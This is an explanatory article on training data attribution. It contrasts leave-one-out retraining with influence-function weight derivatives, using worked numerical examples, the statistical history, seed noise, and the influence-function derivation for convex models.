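# Two counterfactual definitions of training-data importance: retraining without examples and infinitesimal up-weighting

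## What does it mean to say that a training example mattered?

Training data attribution is the study of how a machine-learning model's training examples affect what the model does. Its basic question is how much a single example, such as a photograph, sentence or patient record, mattered to the model's output on a particular input. Two definitions of "mattered" are in wide use. One compares the trained model with a second model trained on the same data minus the example. The other measures the rate at which the trained model would change as the example was given slightly more or less weight during training. Many papers use the second quantity to estimate the first, but the two can give different answers.

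A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss measures how badly the model does on each training example, and training adjusts the parameters to make the sum of the losses small. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl with a single valley, so any minimum that training reaches is as low as the loss goes. Linear regression has a convex loss, but neural networks generally don't.

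### Two definitions

Both definitions are easy to state once every training example carries a weight. Training then minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, L(z_i, \theta),$$

where $z_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ examples, $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ is the loss and $w_i$ is the training weight of example $i$. A weight of 1 includes the example as normal and a weight of 0 leaves it out. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, treat the whole pipeline as one function of these weights: choose $w$, train, and read a single number off the trained model, such as its loss on one test input. That number is the measurement, and $f(w)$ is the measurement as a function of the weights. For $f$ to be a function at all, the same weights must always produce the same model, so Ilyas and Engstrom hold the random parts of training fixed, as does *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026),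 which uses the same set-up.

Write $\mathbf{1}$ for the weights of ordinary training, all equal to 1, and $\mathbf{1}_{-i}$ for the same weights with a 0 in place $i$. The **removal effect** of example $i$ is the measurement after retraining without it, minus the measurement after training on everything:

$$f(\mathbf{1}_{-i}) - f(\mathbf{1}).$$

For a single example, researchers usually call this the leave-one-out effect, or LOO. The **weight derivative** is the slope of the same function at the point where training actually took place:

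$$\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=\mathbf{1}}.$$

Finding the removal effect of every example takes $n$ further training runs, which is out of the question for a large model. The derivative offers a way round this. Multiply the slope by the full change in weight, which is −1 because the weight goes from 1 to 0, and the result is a prediction of the removal effect:

$$f(\mathbf{1}_{-i}) - f(\mathbf{1}) \;\approx\; -\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=\mathbf{1}}.$$

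This step is linear extrapolation, which treats $f$ as a straight line between weight 1 and weight 0. If $f$ is smooth between those weights, the exact removal effect is minus the average slope between them. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives this relation as an integral for interventions of any kind. Linear extrapolation replaces the average slope with the slope at one end.

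The attraction is that one set of slopes can be used to answer many questions. In *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) point out that leaving out any $k$ examples means setting their weights to zero, and that the bootstrap, a statistical method that refits a model on random resamples of its data, means choosing whole-number weights. Their linear approximation estimates the results in all these cases without refitting the model.

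The term "influence function" can be confusing because it has more than one meaning. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2022) uses it for the derivative of the parameters with respect to one weight, and Ilyas and Engstrom use it for the derivative of $f$, however one computes it. Elsewhere it means one particular formula for computing that derivative, which involves the inverse of the Hessian.

### The mean of five numbers

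Take the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and a model with a single parameter $\theta$ and the squared error $(x-\theta)^2$ as its loss. The $\theta$ that minimises the weighted sum of losses is the weighted mean. Let the measurement be $\theta$ itself, give the 10 a weight of $w$ and leave the other four at 1. Then

$$f(w) = \frac{10 + 10w}{4 + w}.$$

The mean is 20/5 = 4 at $w=1$ and 10/4 = 2.5 at $w=0$, so the removal effect of the 10 is −1.5. The slope of the curve is $30/(4+w)^2$, or 1.2 at $w=1$. Linear extrapolation from there gives a change of −1.2, which has the right sign but is a fifth too small in magnitude.

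The straight-line estimate falls short because the mean drops faster as the weight of the 10 goes from 1 to 0. The slope rises from 1.2 to 1.875 because the gap between the mean and the 10 widens from 6 to 7.5, and because the total weight shrinks from 5 to 4, so each remaining unit of weight counts for more. The line drawn at $w=1$ keeps a slope of 1.2, so it gives 3.4 at half weight, where the true mean is 3.33, and 2.8 at zero weight, where the true mean is 2.5. The average slope over this range is exactly 1.5, since the mean drops by 1.5 as the weight drops by 1.

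The gap shrinks as the sample grows. In a sample of $n$ numbers with mean $m$, removing the number $x$ shifts the mean by $(m-x)/(n-1)$, while linear extrapolation predicts $(m-x)/n$. The prediction is 80% of the true change with five numbers and 99.9% with a thousand. This percentage is the same for every number in the sample, so both definitions rank the five numbers in the same order of importance. The 4 equals the mean, so it has no importance under either definition. The percentage is the same for every example only in very simple cases like this one.

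### Statistical origins

The idea of replacing deletion with a small change in weight is older than most of machine learning. In *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, Jaeckel (1972) started from the ordinary jackknife, which gauges an estimate's variance and bias by recomputing it with each observation left out in turn. He noted that leaving an observation out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. He proposed giving it only slightly less weight than the others and taking the limit as the difference goes to zero. A Taylor series connects the two procedures. Its first term is linear extrapolation, and the later terms correct for curvature. For the five numbers above, the first term gives −1.2, the second adds −0.24, and the rest of the series adds the remaining −0.06. Jaeckel summed the squares of the derivatives to estimate variance, rather than using the derivatives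 to rank individual observations, and he showed that for many estimates the two jackknives agree as the sample grows.

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, arrived at a similar derivative while studying a different problem, the robustness of estimators. He treated an estimator as a function of the whole data distribution and studied what is essentially its first derivative. This derivative, the influence curve, describes how the estimate responds to a small extra amount of data at a given value. For the mean, the response is the value minus the mean, which has no upper limit, so a single extreme observation can move the mean by any amount.

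Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far a regression's estimated coefficients move when one data point is deleted, relative to the confidence region around the original estimate. Refitting after each deletion would take $n+1$ regressions for $n$ data points, including the original fit. Cook found a closed formula that needs only the full fit, so computing the exact effect of removal in linear regression takes little computation and no extrapolation. One of his examples, using employment figures for 1947 to 1962, shows that the worst-fitting data point need not be the most influential. After he adjusted for the differing variances of the residuals, 1956 fitted worst, but dropping it had little effect compared with dropping 1951, which moved the estimate to the edge of a 35% confidence region.

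Cook later had doubts about relying on deletion alone. In *Assessment of Local Influence* (1986), he argued that deletion allows only two possibilities: a data point is either exactly as the model assumes or worthless. An analyst may suspect only that some points are twice as noisy as the model assumes, which corresponds to a weight of one half. Cook drew the curve of influence against weight for two hypothetical points, A and B, in a regression. The curves meet at weight 0, so deletion ranks the points as equals, but they differ in between. Near full weight, the fit responds strongly to changes in B's weight and barely to changes in A's. Cook's figures for the curvature at weight 1 imply that linear extrapolation would recover about 5% of the shift caused by deleting A and 99% of the shift caused by deleting B, so B matters about twenty times as much as A when judged by the slope.

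Neither of those two answers has to be an error. The slope at A is a bad guide to what deletion does, but Cook wanted the slope for its own sake, as a measure of how sensitive the analysis is to small departures from its assumptions. Li and colleagues distinguish an estimand, the quantity one wants to know, from an estimator, a procedure for approximating it. They argue that removal and infinitesimal up-weighting are separate interventions that define separate estimands, so two exact rankings can disagree without either being wrong. They checked this on a regularised logistic regression for images of clothing, a convex problem in which they could accurately compute the effects of removal and of finite up-weighting. The rankings diverged as the size of the up-weighting changed.

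Modern machine learning inherited the derivative mostly as a way to estimate the effect of removing an example. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how a model's predictions would change without a given training point. Because retraining for every point is prohibitively slow, they used the up-weighting derivative as an approximation. They computed it without forming or inverting the full Hessian, which made the calculation feasible for models with many parameters. Much of the later literature followed them in stating removal as the goal and computing the derivative.

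### Signs and scales

Papers that agree on all of this can still report scores that differ in sign and by a factor of thousands. Suppose that a training example lowers the loss on some test input. Removing it raises the loss, so its removal effect is positive. Giving it more weight lowers the loss, so its weight derivative is negative. Koh and Liang report the derivative, so a helpful example has a negative score. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use the same sign in their review, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. *RelatIF* (2020) puts a minus sign into the definition so that positive means helpful. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey (2022), *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, also takes positive to mean helpful, and calls helpful examples "proponents" and harmful ones "opponents". In work on language models, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*,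 describe the effect of down-weighting an example, which also makes helpful examples positive, and mention in a footnote that this flips Koh and Liang's sign. All of these conventions assume that the measurement is a loss. If it is the probability of the right answer, helpful examples raise it, and both the removal effect and the weight derivative change sign.

The factor of thousands comes from the choice of variable. Koh and Liang average the loss over the $n$ examples and then add a small extra amount $\epsilon$ of one example's loss:

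$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L(z_j,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_i,\theta).$$

Each example already has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing one means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$, and the two scales are related by $w_i = 1 + n\epsilon$. The derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is therefore $n$ times the derivative with respect to $w_i$. For the 10 in the sample of five, the slope is 6 on Koh and Liang's scale and 1.2 on the other. Multiplying 6 by $-1/5$ gives the same predicted change as before, $-1.2$. On the handwritten-digit data that Koh and Liang used, $n$ was 55,000, so the two slopes differ by that factor.

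A common positive factor doesn't affect the ranking of the examples behind one prediction, so authors often drop it. Sindlinger and colleagues leave $1/n$ out of their formula and also rescale the gradients to unit length so that a few very large ones do not dominate. Such scores can rank examples but no longer predict how much the loss would change. A wrong sign is worse than a missing factor because it reverses the ranking, presenting the most harmful examples as the most helpful.

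### What the question is for

Most methods for explaining a model's output treat the finished model as fixed. They vary the input to see how the output changes, or fit a simpler model around that input. Koh and Liang tried to explain where the model came from, because its parameters derive from the training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd list questions that only this kind of inquiry can address, such as whether the training data support a prediction well or the prediction was just random, and which parts of the data made the prediction better or worse.

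A person can't always guess which training examples mattered by looking for similar ones. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and looked for the training images that affected its output on one particular 7. Some of the harmful images were correctly labelled 7s. The pixels of one were so different from those of the test image that training on it made the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7. Pixel similarity would have counted every training 7 as helpful, because it is never negative for such images.

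An explanation of this sort is a causal claim: the model behaves this way partly because that example was in its training data. The removal effect measures this directly. A weight derivative supports the claim only to the extent that $f$ is close to linear between weights 0 and 1, and for a point like Cook's A it is not. Sindlinger and colleagues give three reasons to want such explanations: debugging, choosing training data, and crediting and paying data owners. If payment depended on the score, the owners of A and B would earn the same under one definition, but B's owner would earn about twenty times as much as A's under the other.

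## What exactly is compared when a model is retrained without some of its data?

Removing the 10 from the five numbers always lowers their mean by 1.5. Neural networks have no comparable formula for the effect of removing an example. Training starts from random parameters and works through the data in small random groups called batches, adjusting the parameters after each one. Two researchers who both "retrain without example $i$" can use different procedures and get different removal effects. Even one researcher who repeats the same procedure with new random numbers will usually get a different effect each time.

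### Ways to leave an example out

There are several ways to remove one example from a batch of eight. Ilyas and Engstrom keep the batch as it is and multiply that example's loss by zero, so the other seven contribute what they did before. In *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on a compressed form of influence function for language models, the batch shrinks to seven examples and later batches keep their contents. If the training code averages the loss over the smaller batch, as is common, each remaining example counts for 1/7 of the step instead of 1/8, about 14% more. Another option is to fill the gap by moving the next example forward. This also changes every later batch in that pass through the data, so the original and retrained runs differ in much more than one example.

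Such changes of order can affect influence scores. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of one class. One of these images had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. The scores came from standard estimation methods rather than retraining, so the estimators may account for some of the difference.

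The length of training is another choice. Researchers often fix the number of epochs, or passes through the data, so a smaller dataset gets fewer training steps. This hardly matters when removing one example among thousands, but it does matter for large groups. One test in *LoRIF* removes up to 58,146 of 232,585 blocks of text and keeps training at three epochs, so removing a quarter of the data also removes a quarter of the training steps. Removing the quarter with the highest influence scores raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 13.1 points, but an unknown part of that increase comes from the shorter training. The shorter training has less effect on the comparison between two scoring methods, which differed by only 0.4 points, because both remove the same number of blocks. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues,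 2025) instead holds the number of steps constant, so each remaining example comes up more often when data is removed.

Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that many training objectives include, raises a similar problem. If we add a penalty of $\lambda\theta^2$ to the sum of squared errors for the five numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the best $\theta$ is the sum of the numbers divided by $n+\lambda$, which is 20/6, or 3.33, when $\lambda=1$. After removing a number, one can either keep $\lambda$ at 1 or scale it with the size of the dataset, which reduces it to 0.8. Code that minimises the average loss plus a fixed penalty does this scaling automatically.

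| Number removed | Change in $\theta$, total penalty kept at 1 | Change in $\theta$, penalty reduced to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.47 | +0.63 |
| 2 | +0.27 | +0.42 |
| 3 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| 4 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.33 | −1.25 |

Removing the 4 has twice the effect of removing the 3 if the total penalty stays the same, but no effect if the penalty is reduced. The weight derivative corresponds to retraining with the unchanged penalty, because changing $w_i$ alters only one example's loss. For the 4, linear extrapolation predicts a change of −0.11, which is reasonably close to the actual change of −0.13 with the unchanged penalty but misleading for the reduced penalty, where the actual change is 0. A researcher who compares derivatives with retraining under the reduced penalty will therefore find an error unrelated to curvature.

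All these choices concern a cold start, in which retraining begins from the original initialisation. Retraining from the already trained parameters, called a warm start, is a different experiment.

Even with the recipe settled, measuring the effect of removing each example individually takes $n+1$ trainings. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs, that means 50,001 models, with only one random run per dataset. *LoRIF* uses 1,024 training sequences in its leave-one-out test but removes only 50 of them, one at a time, with 50 different sets of random numbers. That took 2,550 runs. Covering all 1,024 sequences in the same way would take 51,250.

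### What to do about randomness

The random choices in training usually come from a seed, a number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that the seed can significantly affect an example's influence, but they leave it out of their notation and treat it as fixed. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measured how much different random choices contribute to variation in the quality of an image generator's output, though not in attribution. Varying only the noise added at each step of training such a model reproduced 77% of the usual standard deviation between runs. Varying only the initial parameters reproduced 67%, and varying only the data order 51%. The three variances add up to 130% of the total variance, whereas they would add up to 100% if the sources acted independently, so fixing one source removes less variation than its own figure suggests.

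One response is to average the randomness away. Write $f(w,\xi)$ for the measurement when the training weights are $w$ and $\xi$ stands for all the random choices. The expected removal effect is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[f(\mathbf{1}_{-i},\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_\xi[f(\mathbf{1},\xi)].$$

This describes the training procedure, not any particular model. It is the average effect of leaving the example out when training a new model.

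Averaging over training runs can hide differences that matter in practice. Panda and colleagues imagine two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by a full point in a tenth of runs and does nothing in the rest, so both removals have an expected effect of 0.1 points. A developer who retrains once can count on an improvement only from removing the first example, but one who trains 20 models and keeps the best has an 88% chance of gaining the full point by removing the second.

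Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose comparing the whole distribution of results with and without an example, which they call distributional training data attribution. They define several kinds of influence, depending on what one compares. Mean influence is the difference between the averages, the same quantity as above except that they subtract in the opposite order. Variance influence is the increase in variance after removal. Wasserstein influence measures the distance between the two distributions. For a measurement that is a single number, one can estimate it by sorting the results from each set of runs, pairing them off in order and taking the root mean square of the gaps. If both distributions are bell curves, with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the distance is

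$$W_2 = \sqrt{(m_1-m_2)^2 + (s_1-s_2)^2}.$$

The rankings can differ. Suppose that removing example P shifts the mean by 0.3 and leaves the standard deviation at 0.2, while removing Q shifts the mean by 0.1 and raises the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.7. P has three times the mean influence of Q, but Q has the larger Wasserstein influence, 0.51 compared with 0.3.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the same pattern in a small artificial regression problem with one input. The training point $x_{30}$ has the largest mean influence on the prediction at a chosen input, but $x_{31}$ has the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing $x_{31}$ makes the retrained models disagree with one another much more, but it moves the average prediction only modestly, so a ranking by average effect would place $x_{31}$ well down the list.

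They also compared the rankings for random subsets of two real datasets, one of concrete strength and one of handwritten digits. Rankings by mean and by Wasserstein influence shared 47% of their top tenth for concrete and 54% for digits. Rankings by mean and by variance shared only 8% and 11%, close to the 10% expected from two random orderings. Some of this disagreement could be noise. Their main experiments trained 50 models per subset, and a variance estimated from 50 normally distributed results has a standard error of about 20%. Removing a random tenth of the data may well change the variance by less than that.

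Comparing distributions can also hide whether an example is helpful or harmful, because a Wasserstein distance has no sign. Panda and colleagues keep the sign by treating influence as a hypothesis test. They consider how easily one could tell, from a measurement of a trained model, whether the example was in the training data. They argue that, because training consists of many small steps, a single number can summarise the answer. When both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, this number is the mean effect divided by the standard deviation between runs, up to a choice of sign. But $x_{31}$ is interesting because removing it changes the spread, which the equal-spread assumption rules out.

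### One particular model

Ilyas and Engstrom, who hold every random choice fixed, ask what an example did to one specific model. Their reason starts from the error of any method that predicts the measurement. Let $\hat f(w)$ be the prediction and $f(w)$ the result of a random training run. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

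The cross term is zero because the deviations of random runs from their mean average to zero. A better attribution method can shrink the reducible part, which is the squared distance between the prediction and the average result. The irreducible part is the variance between runs, which no prediction based on the data alone can reduce.

Suppose that the loss on a test input varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that removing an example changes the average loss by 0.001. If predictions are judged by squared error on single runs, the irreducible part of the expected error is 0.02², or 0.0004. A method that ignores the removal adds a reducible error of 0.001², or 0.000001, which is 400 times smaller, so its score would be almost the same as a perfect method's.

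With every random choice fixed, the irreducible error is zero and a perfect prediction is possible in principle. Reusing the same seed is not enough to fix the order of the examples, because shuffling 1,000 examples and shuffling 999 with the same seed generally gives two unrelated orders. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the problem by leaving the removed example in its place with a weight of 0. *LoRIF* describes shuffling the full list before deleting from it, and using software settings that make the arithmetic repeatable.

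Averaging the effect of removing an example over many seeds gives the expected effect, as Ilyas and Engstrom point out, but the effects on individual models can't be recovered from that average. If removing the example raises the loss by 0.01 under one seed and lowers it by 0.01 under another, the average is zero even though the example affected both models. Someone investigating why a deployed model made a particular mistake needs the effect on that model, but an effect that depends on last year's seed doesn't help in deciding whether to keep an example in next year's training set.

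Ilyas and Engstrom also describe the irreducible error as fundamentally unattributable to data. That is true of the random outcome of a particular run, but how much outcomes vary between runs depends on the data. Removing $x_{31}$ increases the irreducible error, and only the distributional approach counts this increase as an effect of $x_{31}$.

### How many runs it takes

The expected effect of one example is usually small compared with the variation between runs. Let $d$ be the expected effect and $s$ the standard deviation between runs, and train $k$ models with the example and $k$ without it, all with independent seeds. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/k}$. For $d$ to equal two standard errors,

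$$k = 8\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2.$$

With $d=0.001$ and $s=0.02$, as above, this comes to 3,200 trainings with the example and 3,200 without it. The runs on the full data can be reused for every example, so a set of 1,024 examples would take 3,200 × 1,025 trainings, or about 3.3 million. Two standard errors is also a lenient threshold. If the true effect is exactly 0.001, about half of such experiments will give a smaller difference and miss it. An effect ten times as large needs only 32 runs on each side.

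Sharing seeds can reduce these numbers. If each run without the example uses the same random choices as a run with it, some of the luck is common to both and disappears when one subtracts. With a correlation of $r$ between the paired results, the number of pairs needed becomes

$$k = 8(1-r)\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2.$$

A correlation of 0.9 reduces the 3,200 to 320, and a correlation of 0.99 reduces it to 32. If the paired runs diverge so much that their results are uncorrelated, sharing seeds does not reduce the number.

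Using the same seed for both runs doesn't remove the variation in the removal effect between seeds. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) separates a seed's effect into a part that is the same for every training set and a part that depends on the training set, and only the common part cancels. If the computation is fully repeatable, a single pair of runs gives the exact removal effect for one model, but it gives little evidence of whether the same example would matter under another seed.

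Vary and colleagues measured the noise in three common tests of attribution methods. They retrained models on random halves of the training data, with 20 or 40 seeds for each half, and compared the variance caused by the seed (noise) with the variance caused by the choice of data (signal). For a typical test input, the ratio of noise to signal was 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. It was much lower for two pretrained language models, at 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text.

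Noise of this kind lowers the score of any attribution method, however good. If $\rho$ is the correlation that a method's predictions would have with noise-free results, $\lambda$ is the noise-to-signal ratio and $R$ is the number of runs averaged for each training set, the observed correlation is

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

On CIFAR-10, a perfect method would score 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. On WikiText-2, it would score 0.85 and 0.96. Averaging more runs per subset reduces the noise but leaves fewer subsets for the same amount of compute. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise from repeated runs on the same subset and subtract it, using a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman devised in 1904. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two runs per subset left much less bias than averaging over 20 runs.

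Those figures are for removing half of the data, which produces a large signal. If effects add up, the variance between random halves of $n$ examples is about $n/4$ times the variance between single removals, so the noise-to-signal ratio is about $n/4$ times as high for single removals. For the 4,656 pieces of text in WikiText-2, the ratio rises from 0.39 to about 450. Even a perfect method would then need about 1,900 runs per removed example to reach a correlation of 0.9, and more than 180,000 for CIFAR-10. These figures are rough because effects don't add up exactly, but they explain why researchers who test attribution methods on neural networks usually remove many examples at once.

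### Is leave-one-out broken or just noisy?

Earlier researchers had reported that influence functions can't predict the results of leave-one-out retraining in neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". They argue that the predictions looked bad because removing one example barely shifts the distribution of results, and researchers had trained too few models to see the shift. Mlodozeniec and Reid give the same explanation in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, a conference poster for the same work, and add that influence functions "can do leave-one-out".

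Their evidence comes from a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. They removed one example at a time, retrained for 580 steps each time and recorded the prediction for one test input. For individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual results was close to zero. When they compared means over seeds instead, the correlation approached 90% as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. The full and retrained models used independent seeds, so the agreement didn't depend on pairing similar runs.

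The experiment shows convincingly that noise can hide a real signal, but not that influence functions would have found it. The predictions came from unrolled differentiation, which computes the weight derivative by applying the chain rule through every training step, rather than from the inverse-Hessian formula that earlier researchers had criticised. Mlodozeniec and colleagues connect the two methods with a theorem about long training runs and a separate experiment. The leave-one-out result also covers only one test input and one small network, and a correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effects were the right size.

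The leave-one-out test in *LoRIF* is closer to the methods under dispute. It uses GPT-2, two compressed versions of influence functions and 487 test passages. Each removal is repeated in 50 training runs, each paired with a full-data run that uses the same seed, and the influence scores are also averaged over 50 models. The rank correlation between scores and measured effects is only 0.36 for one method and 0.40 for the other. The reported margins of error, about ±0.01, account for the choice of test passages but not for the choice of the 50 removed examples or the remaining noise between runs.

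Noise alone probably does not account for such low figures. For a perfect method to score 0.40, the variance of the noise left after averaging would have to be about five times the variance of the true effects. Vary and colleagues trained GPT-2 with almost the same settings, so their WikiText-2 ratio offers a rough check. Scaled to single removals from 1,024 examples, it comes to about 100 for one run and 2 for an average of 50. With a ratio of 2, a perfect method would score about 0.58. The true ceiling is probably higher, because *LoRIF* switched off dropout, one source of randomness, in its test and because a single example has more effect in a smaller training set.

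Noise therefore probably explains only part of the shortfall. The rest could come from compressing the gradients, approximating the Hessian, or a real difference between the weight derivative and the effect of removal. The 50 runs per removal would be enough to estimate the noise directly and correct for it, which would test the "just noisy" claim better than borrowing a ratio from another experiment.

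## What does infinitesimal up-weighting measure, and when does it predict removal?

In large networks, noise between training runs and approximations to the Hessian obscure any real difference between the weight derivative and the removal effect. Convex models avoid both problems. Training reaches the same minimum whatever the starting point or the order of the data, so retraining gives one definite answer, and many convex models are small enough to use the full Hessian. For these models, the influence function gives the weight derivative exactly, so any remaining disagreement with retraining comes from using a linear approximation to predict the effect of removal.

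### Deriving the influence function

Keep every training weight at 1 except that of example $i$, and let $\hat\theta(w_i)$ be the parameters that minimise

$$\sum_{j\neq i} L(z_j,\theta) + w_i\,L(z_i,\theta).$$

Writing $\hat\theta(w_i)$ as a function of the weight assumes that the loss has a single minimum. A strictly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction, has at most one.

At a minimum the gradient is zero:

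$$\sum_{j\neq i} \nabla L(z_j,\hat\theta(w_i)) + w_i\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta(w_i)) = 0.$$

This holds only if training actually reaches the minimum. If it holds for every weight near 1, the left-hand side stays at zero as the weight changes, so its derivative with respect to $w_i$ is zero too. The weight affects the left-hand side in two ways, directly as a multiplier and indirectly by moving the parameters. Differentiating both at $w_i=1$ gives

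$$g_i + H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dw_i} = 0,$$

where $g_i=\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ is the example's gradient at the trained parameters and $H$ is the Hessian of the whole training loss. This step needs a loss with second derivatives. Solving for the change in the parameters gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dw_i} = -H^{-1} g_i,$$

which requires an invertible Hessian. The inverse does not exist if the loss has no curvature in some direction, as happens in linear regression with more parameters than examples and no regularisation. The parameters could then slide in that direction at no cost, and the data would not determine where they end up. A regularisation penalty adds its own curvature to $H$ and leaves the rest of the derivation unchanged.

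The last step turns a change in parameters into a change in the measurement. Write the measurement as $m(\theta)$, so that $f(w)=m(\hat\theta(w))$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = -\nabla m(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

Linear extrapolation multiplies this by −1, so the predicted removal effect is $\nabla m^\top H^{-1} g_i$.

We can check the formula on the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Each squared error has a second derivative of 2, so the five sum to $H=10$. The mean is 4, so the gradient for the 10 is $-2(10-4)=-12$. The formula gives $12/10=1.2$, the same slope as before.

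The derivation also assumes that the objective has one term per example, so that setting one weight to zero removes an example. Some losses, such as the one used in Cox regression, don't have this form. Cox regression models how long patients survive, and each death contributes a term that compares the patient with everyone still at risk, so one patient can appear in many terms. In *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, Deng, Tang and Ma (2024) use the more general statistical definition and replace its derivative with a finite difference. They report estimates close to those from leave-one-out retraining, at up to 1,000 times the speed.

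### Reading the formula

The example's gradient, $g_i$, measures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters at the end of training, and in which direction. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. When an example is removed, the parameters move until the remaining gradients sum to zero again. An example with zero gradient has no influence. In two-class logistic regression, a standard convex classifier, the size of the gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. If the model gets an example right with 99% confidence, that example's gradient is one-fiftieth the size it would be if the model were undecided on the same inputs.

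The inverse Hessian describes how easily the parameters move when an example is up-weighted. Koh and Liang say it measures the "resistance" of the other training points. A gradient of a given size moves the parameters much less in directions where many examples make the loss curve steeply than in directions where few do.

One of their case studies shows how much this can matter. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict hospital readmission, after removing all but four of the 24 children under ten. Three of those four had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these test children, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The model had a separate input for being a child, and only those four patients supplied data on it, so little else constrained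 its weight.

The last factor, $\nabla m$, describes which parameter changes affect the measurement. A training example can move some parameters a long way and still have no influence on a prediction that doesn't depend on them.

Koh and Liang tested the effect of removing factors from the formula, using their classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s. Without the part of the gradient that reflects how badly the model fits each example, many images that should have scored close to zero scored high. Without the inverse Hessian, the scores no longer identified the correctly labelled 7s that harm the prediction.

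The formula also takes little compute to apply to many examples. The computationally demanding step, solving for $H^{-1}\nabla m$, does not depend on the training example, so one can do it once for each measurement and then multiply the result by each example's gradient.

### The exact relation in linear regression

Linear regression has a formula for the effect of any weight, so it shows exactly how far linear extrapolation falls short. Suppose that the model predicts $x^\top\theta$ and minimises the sum of squared errors. Let $A=\sum_j x_jx_j^\top$ and let $e_i=y_i-x_i^\top\hat\theta$ be the residual, the gap between the example's true value and the model's prediction. Setting the gradient of the re-weighted loss to zero and subtracting the original solution gives

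$$\big(A+(w_i-1)\,x_ix_i^\top\big)\big(\hat\theta(w_i)-\hat\theta\big) = (w_i-1)\,x_i e_i.$$

The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard rule for updating the inverse of a matrix, turns this into

$$\hat\theta(w_i)-\hat\theta = \frac{(w_i-1)\,A^{-1}x_i e_i}{1+(w_i-1)\,h_i}, \qquad h_i = x_i^\top A^{-1} x_i.$$

The numerator is the change that linear extrapolation predicts. The denominator corrects this prediction and depends on the example only through its **leverage**, $h_i$. Removing the example sets its weight to 0, which divides the prediction by $1-h_i$. Adding a second copy sets the weight to 2, which divides the prediction by $1+h_i$. Linear extrapolation therefore underestimates the effect of removing an example and overestimates the effect of duplicating it.

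Leverage runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far an example's inputs stand apart from the rest. If the example's true value rises by 1 and the model is refit, its predicted value rises by $h_i$, so when leverage is close to 1, the prediction changes by almost as much as the true value. The $n$ leverages sum to the number of parameters $d$, so their average is $d/n$. The mean of five numbers has one parameter, so each number has leverage 1/5, which is why extrapolation recovered 80% of each removal effect. For Cook's hypothetical point A, extrapolation recovered only 5%, which corresponds to a leverage of 0.95.

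A small example shows how badly extrapolation can go wrong. We fit a line through the origin, $y=\theta x$, to four points at $x=1$, $y=1$ and one point at $x=6$, $y=0$. The least-squares $\theta$ is the sum of the products $xy$ divided by the sum of the squares $x^2$, which is 4/40, or 0.1. The point at $x=6$ contributes 36 of the 40, so its leverage is 0.9. Without it, the line passes through the other four points and $\theta$ is 1.

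| Change to the data | New $\theta$ | Actual change | Linear extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the point (6, 0) | 1 | +0.9 | +0.09 |
| Add a second point (6, 0) | 0.053 | −0.047 | −0.09 |
| Remove one point (1, 1) | 0.077 | −0.0231 | −0.0225 |

The predicted effect of removing the distant point is a tenth of the true effect, while the prediction for one of the ordinary points is within 3%. The distant point matters four times as much as an ordinary one when measured by the weight derivative, but 39 times as much when measured by removal.

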